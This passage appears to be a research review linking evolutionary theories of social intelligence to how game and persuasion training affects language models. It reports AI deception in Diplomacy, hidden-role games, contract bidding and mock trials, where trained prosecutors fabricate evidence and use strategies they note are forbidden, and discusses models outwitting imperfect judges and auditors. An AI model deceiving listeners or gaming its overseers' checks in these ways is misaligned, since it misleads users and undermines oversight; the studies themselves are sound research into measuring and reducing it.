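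Researchers could distinguish between these two views by training a model in contests, then giving it a task in which everyone wants the same result and clearly telling it so. If training instilled a motive, the model should keep treating others as opponents. If only incentives matter, its behaviour should change with the payoffs, at least once it has had a chance to learn them.

Others might say that we can learn nothing about trained models from the evolutionary story. Several writers come close to this by denying that language models are agents in the relevant sense. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) describes the models as a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to treating language models as agents rather than models. *The Embodied Hijack* notes that they lack the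 self-maintenance of living things and classes their social behaviour as a simulation without real coordination.

This objection is strong against claims about a model's motives but weaker against claims about incentives. A program can learn to produce false statements because they earn reward, even if it isn't an agent and doesn't understand them. Developers also increasingly give models memory, tools and long tasks. According to *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, pursuing long-term objectives in this way can lead to unexpected sub-goals even when the underlying model is safe.

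### Where motives come from

Even in animals, the pressure that favoured a trait does not determine how they use it now. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how the hormone oxytocin helps mammal mothers bond with their infants, and how friendships and alliances grew out of the same system. Male chimpanzees groom one another to build coalitions, which they then use to rise in rank, so a capacity with roots in maternal care helps them compete. Similarly, a model could use what it learnt in contests to help someone.

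Competitive pressure can even produce cooperative motives, since competition for descendants can favour kindness. Kuipers quotes Darwin's argument that a tribe with many sympathetic and faithful members would defeat its rivals. Members could be sincerely loyal to one another even though loyalty spread because it helped tribes win wars. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that strong competition between groups may be a good way to teach AI agents to cooperate. But if teammates share the same interests and one team's gain is another's loss, a model might learn to help its teammates and distrust everyone else.

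Training leaves a similar gap between reward and motive, because several motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. Suppose an AI seller learns to tell the truth while its customers check every claim it makes. It may tend to be honest with everyone, or only with people who can check. Both tendencies earn the same reward, and they lead to different behaviour only when a customer cannot check.

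### Starting from human text

Natural selection had no examples of social behaviour to start from. Leibo and colleagues stress that useful complex behaviour hardly ever arises by chance, which is why a sequence of gradually harder challenges matters so much in their theory. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has already learnt from human examples of lying and helping. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes such models as powerful "imitation engines".

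Reinforcement learning can therefore make a language model deceive more often without having to teach it how. If so, a few rewards might change a model's disposition long before they improve its capability. Its score on false-belief tests could stay flat while it became much more likely to mislead people. Researchers would miss this unless they measured both its test score and its tendency to mislead, before and after training.

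Imitation may not teach a model to sustain a long relationship, however. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, imagine an AI assistant that allocates work unfairly in an office. Colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints. It never learns to ask, because human assistants seldom provoke that reaction and its training data contain no examples of it. They also show mathematically why copying people through a long interaction is hard. A person's next action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. If both partners choose between two actions in each round, there are 64 possible histories after three rounds and more than a million after ten.

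Çelikok and colleagues propose that the assistant imitate a person only until it has learnt what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy to which the partner's best response is also good for the partner. Its objective is to minimise what they call altruistic regret, the amount by which the partner's total payoff falls short of a cooperative benchmark. If the benchmark is 0.6 per round and the partner gets 0.5 in each of ten rounds, the regret is 1.0.

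This is an unusually direct cooperative objective, since it depends on the partner's payoff and not the assistant's own. But it still rewards outcomes, so it does not penalise the assistant for steering people as long as they end up better off. Çelikok and colleagues write that the assistant tries to "coerce" its partner into a strategy that serves the partner well.

### Rewarding the method

Developers can also reward the way a model reaches a result. Natural selection cannot do this, because a trait spreads whenever it helps its carriers leave more descendants, however it does so. The closest biological parallel is a breeder, such as Belyaev, who selected foxes for tameness.

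Kuipers shows how a reward for method can change the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners decide separately whether to testify against each other. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves three. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves four years. Kuipers counts each year as −1, then adds 1 for staying silent and subtracts 1 for testifying, as a measure of trustworthiness. One prisoner's payoffs are then:

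| | If the other stays silent | If the other testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, years only | −1 | −4 |
| Testifies, years only | 0 | −3 |
| Stays silent, with trustworthiness | 0 | −3 |
| Testifies, with trustworthiness | −1 | −4 |

If only years in prison count, testifying is better by 1 whatever the other prisoner does. When trustworthiness is included, staying silent is better by 1. Any bonus and matching penalty above 0.5 each would make silence the better choice, because together they would exceed the year that testifying saves. Kuipers accepts that this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that the original model was wrong to leave trust out.

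AI developers need someone to judge whether the model behaved well, which is difficult. In this example the judge sees every choice, but a developer may see only what a model said and how the listener reacted. A lie that looks like an honest mistake, or like the truth, can earn the bonus too. Leibo and colleagues describe a similar problem with reputations, which give cheats a reason to look better than they are. They also observe that a society can appoint watchmen to stop cheating, but then needs someone to watch the watchmen. A developer who rewards honesty through an imperfect judge may therefore start a new contest, in which the model gets reward for outwitting the judge.

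## What competitive games teach language models

### From hide-and-seek to Diplomacy

A simulated game of hide-and-seek produced something close to Humphrey's ratchet. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with boxes and ramps that the players could move and lock in place. The hiders earned 1 point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost 1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the opposite. The players were small neural networks without language and learnt by self-play.

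In Baker and colleagues' simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes after about 25 million games, although nothing in the reward referred to boxes or ramps. By about 100 million games, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders had learnt to lock the ramps away first. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that, but after 380 million games the seekers discovered a quirk in the simulated physics that let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

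The contest also produced teamwork, because teammates shared one reward. Hiders fetched separate boxes for the same shelter, and teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a lone hider did. Their skills carried over only partly to five new tasks, such as returning to a starting point or building to a plan. The hide-and-seek players did better than two comparison groups on three of these tasks. The game did not measure whether any player worked out what another believed.

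Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe, requires players to judge what others think and intend. Seven players make private deals before each turn, and nothing forces them to keep their word. Each needs allies to make progress but wants to win alone. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero, a program from Meta, infers players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations. It plans its moves and then writes messages to suit the plan. Playing anonymously in 40 online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

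Meta called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain the broken promise, because Cicero had agreed to the invasion before making it. Another time, after a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

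In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often players broke commitments in 24 games between Cicero and people. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.8% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Yet the players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, about twice the share for human messages. Players often misjudged honesty, and caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. The program used to detect broken commitments also made many errors, and only about half of those it flagged were real.

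The two findings are compatible. Cicero sometimes deceived people, but probably less often than people deceived one another. Cicero is weak evidence about how a reward for winning affects honesty, because Meta trained it on a selection of truthful human messages and had it describe the moves it expected to make. It also won mostly through tactics. When copies of Cicero played one another, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

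### Self-play on small zero-sum games

Developers can also apply the reward for winning directly to what a language model writes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, did this with three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, a simple trading negotiation and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. At the end, the winning side's turns earn 1 and the losing side's earn −1. In a draw, both sides' turns earn 0.

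Some roles are easier to win from than others, such as going first in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each role in each game and judge every result against it:

advantage = reward − average reward for that role

If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, subtracting each role's average makes a win, scored as 1, count for 0.6 in the first role and 1.4 in the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and produced little more than moves.

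Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, improved from an average of 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average to 39.7%. Models that had already been through later stages of training gained only about 1 to 2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits useful in both games and mathematics, such as working through possible cases one at a time.

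Self-play also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. A model that trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's, which suggests that it learnt to exploit that opponent. The self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself, so the challenge grew with its skill. This is what Leibo and colleagues' theory of autocurricula predicts.

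SPIRAL offers less evidence about social skill. In an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception, the trained model won 84% of its games against another Gemini model, while the base model won about 50%. But an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 76%. In a dice game, the base model won 0.2% of its games and the instruction-tuned model won 98%. Much of the improvement in games may therefore come from learning to follow instructions. None of the eight sets of questions tested theory of mind.

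### When a win or loss is too little to learn from

Two-player games also leave out allies. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon, a minority tries to avoid detection by a majority who do not know one another's roles. The players discuss their suspicions in public and then vote, so everyone has to judge who is lying and persuade others.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on six games of this kind, giving a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Progress was erratic. In Werewolf the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38, and in Avalon it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. One difficulty is that a player can argue well and still lose because a teammate votes badly. A reward based only on the outcome then discourages the good arguments along with everything else the player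 said.

The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. Winning in this role depended mainly on a single inference, and the reward for winning did train a model to read others. The evil team can still win after failing in its missions if the Assassin correctly names Merlin, a good player who knows who the evil players are. The model, which always played the Assassin, improved steadily and also learnt to say very little until the final guess.

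Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded particular skills directly. Rewarding one small model for identifying hidden roles from a transcript raised its accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. They then trained whole teams with rewards for both identifying roles and influencing votes. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained team won 72% to 96% of its games against nine different models playing the werewolves.

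This method depends on knowing everyone's hidden role, which a game engine records but a developer studying real conversations usually doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues also warn that rewarding influence alone could produce a model that is good at moving a group towards the wrong decision.

### The same model as detective and impostor

A month later, He, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results from wins and losses alone in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on three hidden-role games and tested them on three others. One of the training games was Werewolves, in which two werewolves kill a player each night and everyone votes each day on whom to execute. One villager, the Seer, can learn each night whether a player is a werewolf. The test games included Chameleon, in which every player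 but one knows a secret word and gives a one-word clue to it. The remaining player, the Chameleon, has to blend in, or guess the word if caught.

Training had two stages.

1. The model imitated the winners' turns in 292 games played by other, mostly stronger models.
2. The model then learnt by reinforcement. It played one seat, frozen copies of the first-stage model played its teammates, and Google's Gemma-3-27B played the other team. For each update, the model played 36 starting positions eight times each.

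Repeating games from the same starting position helps separate skill from a lucky deal. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the model wins six of eight games from one position. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so each win counts for (1 − 0.5)/0.866, or about 0.58, and each loss for about −1.73. If the model wins all eight, each game counts for zero and the model learns nothing from them, because the scores are all the same.

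The version with 4 billion parameters won 33% of the training games against Gemma-3-27B before training, 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 updates of reinforcement learning. On the three test games, it won 39%, 40% and 54% at the same stages. Imitation therefore helped almost entirely with familiar games, while reinforcement learning also helped with new ones. The best prompting method, a written strategy guide for each game, won 42% of the training games and 43% of the test games.

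The 54% figure overstates how well the training usually works, because He and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on the test games. When they repeated the same training, the new model reached 51% early on but fell to 38% after 180 updates. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method ended at 46% on average. More training didn't help the main model either, which after 240 updates won 86% of the training games but only 45% of the test games. Results on the training games were much steadier, and models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters also won more than 80% of them.

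The imitation stage may explain why He and colleagues succeeded where Zhang and colleagues struggled, since a model that already plays sensibly wins often enough to learn from its wins. But the two studies also used different models, games and opponents.

The experiment nearly separates the two evolutionary pressures within one model. The model wins by pooling information with teammates when it plays on the majority side, and by misleading the other players when it plays on the hidden side. The researchers tested both sides against Gemma-3-27B and against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not played against in training. The table gives win rates across all six games.

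| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning against Gemma-3-27B improved the majority side's results about as much against the new opponent as against Gemma-3-27B. The hidden side gained 22.5 points against Gemma-3-27B but none against the new opponent. Deceptive skill can carry over between opponents, since imitation had earlier raised the hidden side's wins against both. But what the hidden side then learnt through reinforcement learning seems to have worked only against the opponent it trained with.

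The two pressures overlap somewhat, since majority players also have to outwit their opponents and two werewolves have to work together. In the tests, the trained model played every member of its own team, so the majority side's gains show that it could cooperate with copies of itself against unfamiliar opponents. They do not show how it would do with unfamiliar partners.

### How the players changed their behaviour

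During reinforcement learning, players on the majority side became better at finding the hidden player and at acting together. The share of their votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% after imitation to 82% in the training games, and from 47% to 64% in the test games. In Werewolves, Seers revealed what they had learnt in 63% of their speeches, up from 35%. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15.

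Some of this coordination was crude. In one game the Seer said that two players were suspicious because they were pushing the others to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the speech word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They then executed a werewolf, so the copying worked. Copying peaked after 120 updates, when about half of the model's speeches were near-copies of earlier ones. Hidden players copied too, usually from opponents, which helped them blend in.

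Hidden players also changed how they deceived. The share of their speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%, and white lies, such as pretending to agree, also fell. The figures for false statements exclude Undercover, where hidden players often described the majority's secret word as if it were their own. He and colleagues suggest that agents came to prefer accusations because the game record can refute a false claim but not a false suspicion. Another language model labelled the speeches, but the researchers agreed with all 16 labels for framing and white lies in a sample they checked.

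He and colleagues used AI-LieDar to test whether these habits appeared outside games. In its dialogues, an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is trying to sell. Concealing the problem or being evasive about it counts as a partial lie.

| Share of dialogues | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
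| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright falsehood | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Training the model to imitate winners made it more truthful. Reinforcement learning then replaced many outright falsehoods with partial lies but did not significantly change the share of truthful answers. A customer might prefer an evasive answer to a false one because it leaves room for another question. But evasion is also harder to prove, and anyone who counted only false statements would conclude that the model had become more honest.

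### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Evolving Deception* that deception emerges spontaneously when AI agents compete and adapt. They created 50 scenarios in which two AI bidders try to win a contract. An AI client chooses between them based on what they say, and an AI auditor compares their statements with their true costs and abilities. In one scenario, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs at least 21 days and $3,500, and the other needs 10 days and $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

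After a session of five rounds, a bidder reviews what happened and why it won or lost, then rewrites its own instructions. Its parameters never change. Ying and colleagues call this self-evolution. They tried it with six models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the instructions did not mention lying, the models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before they had revised anything, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose in all six models, by between 12 and 20 percentage points. The revision therefore increased deception that was already present.

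Ying and colleagues also describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in game theory means one that no rare alternative can beat once everybody uses it. Testing for such a strategy would require following a population of bidders over many generations, but in this experiment each bidder revised its instructions once.

The revised bidders won between 20% and 48% of contests, up from between 2% and 10%. It is unclear what this increase measures. Before the revision, the first bidder won at most 10% of the single-round contests and the second at most 4%, so most contests apparently had no winner, although the client was told to choose one of them.

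OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both client and auditor. Ying and colleagues checked its judgments against those of two human experts on 50 sessions. The experts agreed with 96% of the client's choices and largely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), so the measurements are reasonably sound. The greater problem is that the client could not check any claim and had no memory of earlier bidders, so the experiment provides little evidence about markets where customers can ask for references or refuse to come back.

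### Whether deception transfers

Ying and colleagues also took strategies that bidders had developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others, this time with explicit permission to lie. The Gemini and Qwen bidders won every contest when advised to win at all costs, but Qwen won only 67% when advised not to lie. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a general skill, whereas honest strategies have to suit the situation.

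He and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, although their model's gains in deception disappeared when it met a new opponent. Ying and colleagues changed the subject of the negotiation and kept the same client, while He and colleagues changed the players whom the model had to fool. Against the familiar Gemma-3-27B, their model did well even in an unfamiliar game. After 180 training updates, it won 52 of 60 games of Resistance as the spies, who secretly sabotage missions.

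The results are consistent with each other if a deceiver mainly learns what a particular listener will believe. That knowledge would help on any subject, as long as the listener stayed the same. Ying and colleagues tested only ten scenarios and three models. Repeating their test with a different client would show whether this explanation is right.

### How the predictions fared

Both evolutionary accounts predicted that contests would make models better at reading rivals. The hidden-role games support this, because majority players identified the hidden player more often, even in games they had not trained on. This result is not enough to support the narrow Machiavellian account, which attributes the improvement to outwitting others rather than to practice in reasoning. SPIRAL's gains in mathematics show that contests also train general reasoning. None of these studies compared its players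 with a model trained on puzzles, which would help separate the two explanations.

Skill was also expected to level off unless opponents varied. The hide-and-seek players did stop finding new strategies. The model in He and colleagues' study instead kept improving at familiar games against the same opponent but got worse at new games, so its rising win rate did not reflect its loss of general skill.

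The villagers won or lost together, so their training was cooperative as well as competitive. Dafoe and colleagues had suggested that contests between groups could teach cooperation in this way. The villagers' coordination therefore does not clearly count against the cooperative account, which predicted that contests would not teach joint goals. It is also doubtful that they had a joint goal in Tomasello's sense, which requires partners to keep their different roles in mind, since Shirley's speech suggests that she had lost track even of her own. Purely one-against-one training, as in SPIRAL, would be a cleaner test, but Liu and colleagues left cooperative games to future work, which projects such as MARSHAL have since taken up.

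In games where other players could compare a claim with the record, framing became more common and plain falsehoods became rarer, so the prediction that contests would increase deception was too simple. The Machiavellian arms race implies roughly this result when listeners can check claims. The hidden players moved towards deceptions that nobody could disprove, much like the baboon PA, which screamed only out of its helpers' sight. The bidders, whose client could check nothing, told more falsehoods after their revision.

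The assistant dialogues offer evidence on whether training in contests gives a model a lasting motive to beat other people. If it did, the model should have become less truthful with customers, but it showed no significant drop in truthfulness. It became more evasive, but each dialogue gave it a reason to conceal something, so incentives could explain the evasiveness without any new motive. None of these studies gave a model trained in contests a task in which everyone wants the same result, which would help distinguish a new motive from a response to incentives.

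## What rewards for persuasion and approval teach language models

The bidders in Ying and colleagues' contests only rewrote their own instructions. Developers can also train a model directly on how well it persuades listeners. Under both evolutionary accounts, this should make the model better at judging what listeners believe and lead it to lie where lies work better than the truth. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 mostly found an increase in falsehoods. The evidence that models also learnt to understand people is less direct, because researchers usually measured how persuasive the models were, not how well they understood their listeners.

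### What changes people's minds about politics

The largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in one experiment 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

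Hackenburg and colleagues used a persuasion reward to select a model's replies without changing the model's parameters. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the model being tested wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This added 2.32 points of persuasion in two open models from Meta. The smaller one went from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Training the same Meta models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations added almost nothing. In commercial models, selecting replies this way added only 0.63 points, perhaps because the possible replies were too similar.

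Information about the listener mattered less. Some models received a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, gender and political party. This personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, which suggests that persuasion didn't depend mainly on reading the individual. But models without this information could still learn about participants from what they said, so reading people may still have helped.

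Models were most persuasive when they used facts and evidence, or what looked like them. Models told to supply information were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Models told to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own experiences, did worse than those given the simple instruction. Both of these techniques depend more on understanding the listener. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions.

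Models were less accurate where they were more persuasive. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89 points. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate, compared with about 0.9 inaccurate claims in the average condition. These results fit the cooperative account's prediction that rewarding persuasion would not make a model better at informing people, since listeners got more claims but a smaller share of them were accurate.

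Yet the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable persuasive benefit once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims. A model can mislead people in this way without predicting what they would be willing to believe.

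The participants were paid volunteers, and people might not otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about politics. GPT-4o, using web searches, rated the accuracy of most of the claims, but its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different life stories, who each wrote down their thoughts about the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of them chose.

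In a second version, called text feedback, the model also trained to predict what each of the 20 people had thought:

loss = loss on the winning message + sum of the losses on the 20 people's thoughts

Training on text feedback lowers the loss by making the model assign a higher probability to what listeners wrote. The model therefore learns to anticipate listeners' reactions as well as to persuade them. Persuasion training rarely includes a direct reward for predicting how people will react.

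El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. They then had GPT-4o look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new items in each field. The table gives the share of messages in which GPT-4o found harmful content, with the relative change in brackets.

| Content | Model | Untrained | Winning messages only | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
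| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
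| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Some of the large relative increases were small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, an increase of about three posts in every hundred. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose 57.1%, from nine misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 15. Many of the falsehoods were minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing that had killed at least 78.

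Disinformation in Llama's posts fell after training, even though the trained model attracted more readers. Llama had started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and still had slightly more after training. Competing for an audience therefore doesn't always increase disinformation.

Training the model to predict the audience's thoughts, a method called text feedback, added little. Against the untrained model, the simpler method's average win rate was 3.2 percentage points above 50% in sales, 3.3 in elections and 4.1 on social media. With text feedback, it was 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0 points above. The two methods had similar effects on harmful content on average. El and Zou note that the model might only have learned the style that GPT-4o-mini prefers, in which case even these small gains would not reflect a better understanding of people.

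The gains in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The harmful content depended more on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with listeners described only by facts such as age, education and income, the models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism rose. But campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Neither simulated audience could check whether a message was true. El and Zou note that real customers might discover and punish a false one.

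### Inventing evidence in mock trials

False claims are easier to count against a fixed record. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built mock trials from 1,221 cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model acted as the prosecutor, received a list of the evidence and argued for a conviction over three rounds. In each round, a larger Qwen model acting as the juror replied and gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. Apart from a small bonus for the right format, the prosecutor's reward was the rise in this probability over the trial.

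A neutral juror started with a 0.5 probability of guilt, and a stubborn one started with 0.1. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.49 on average. After 100 training updates, the model raised it by 0.86, to about 0.96. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and surveillance video from a pub, although none of the trials took place after 1913. Prosecutors also distorted real evidence and told the juror what probability to adopt. They fabricated something in 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training with a stubborn juror, who was harder to convince. The behavior carried over to two tasks the model was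 not trained on, inviting a buyer to view a house and giving a patient nutrition advice.

The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. There was also no defence lawyer to object. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from a persuasion reward when the listener is especially easy to deceive.

Honest persuasion worked too. Wei and colleagues classified the prosecutors' arguments into 42 strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned, and correlated the use of each with the juror's final probability across 8,800 trials. Because strong cases could make any strategy look effective, the researchers first subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and instructions. Misrepresentation, fabrication and dictating the juror's belief had some of the highest correlations, but logical argument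 also correlated with larger shifts. The reward gave the prosecutors no reason to prefer honest strategies to dishonest ones. The results are only correlations, but they differ from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims gave no extra help in persuading people. A likely reason is that the juror had instructions to trust the evidence, while people could doubt what a chatbot told them.

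### Whether the prosecutors knew they were lying

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Wei and colleagues therefore collected claims that the prosecutors had fabricated before, halfway through and after training, and asked the models whether each claim about the case was true.

Wei and colleagues asked the model about the claim in two ways. In the first, the model saw only the background of the case, the evidence and the claim. In the second, it returned to the trial just before the claim had first appeared, and the judge interrupted to require a truthful answer. If the model recognised the claim as false, the fabrication could have been deception. If it accepted the claim as true, they treated the fabrication as a hallucination, an error the model does not notice.

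They found evidence of both. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But when models from different stages judged the same claims, those with more training accepted more of them as true. Models also made more mistakes during a trial than outside it. The test cannot show what happened with any particular claim, because a model that rejects a claim when asked about it may not have checked it while arguing.

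Persuasion training can make a model mislead people more often while making it worse at telling truth from falsehood. This is compatible with Byrne's view that primates can deceive without reading minds, but fits less well with the idea of an arms race between ever better mind-readers.

### Why penalties worked better than lie detection

Wei and colleagues then tried to make the prosecutors persuasive without the misconduct. Listing permitted and forbidden strategies in the instructions helped at first, as did fine-tuning on 614 clean trials, in which an auditing model had found no forbidden strategy. Fine-tuning on clean trials by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini initially cut the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's use of forbidden strategies by 45%. But when training on the juror's belief resumed, the prosecutors soon returned to the forbidden strategies. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that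 a strategy was forbidden, then used it in their arguments anyway.

The reward itself had to change. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that the auditor found:

reward = final probability − initial probability − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies

Suppose a prosecutor can move a juror from 0.1 to 0.96 with three forbidden strategies, or to 0.6 with honest arguments. Without the penalty, the dishonest case receives a reward of 0.86 and the honest one 0.5. The penalty subtracts 0.9 from the dishonest case's reward, leaving −0.04, so the honest case receives the higher reward.

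The table shows how the prosecutors changed after 200 updates with the penalty and the list of strategies, with and without the clean trials from GPT-5.4-mini.

| Change after 200 updates | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden strategies, without clean trials | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Forbidden strategies, with clean trials | −72.1% | −60.5% |
| Shift in the juror's belief, without clean trials | +27.3% | +26.0% |
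| Shift in the juror's belief, with clean trials | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The combination probably worked because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already tries. The penalty made forbidden strategies less rewarding, and the clean trials gave the prosecutor effective honest arguments it rarely came up with itself. Clean trials the prosecutors produced themselves brought no lasting advantage, which supports this explanation.

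The penalty reduced coercion, such as dictating the juror's belief, more than it reduced distortion. One reason may be that fabrication counted only once per trial, so inventing more facts after the first did not increase the penalty. Another weakness is that the same Qwen model acted as both juror and auditor, and a prosecutor might learn which violations it tends to miss. However, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials, including trials by prosecutors that had trained with the penalty. The pattern was similar with a juror from another company, DeepSeek.

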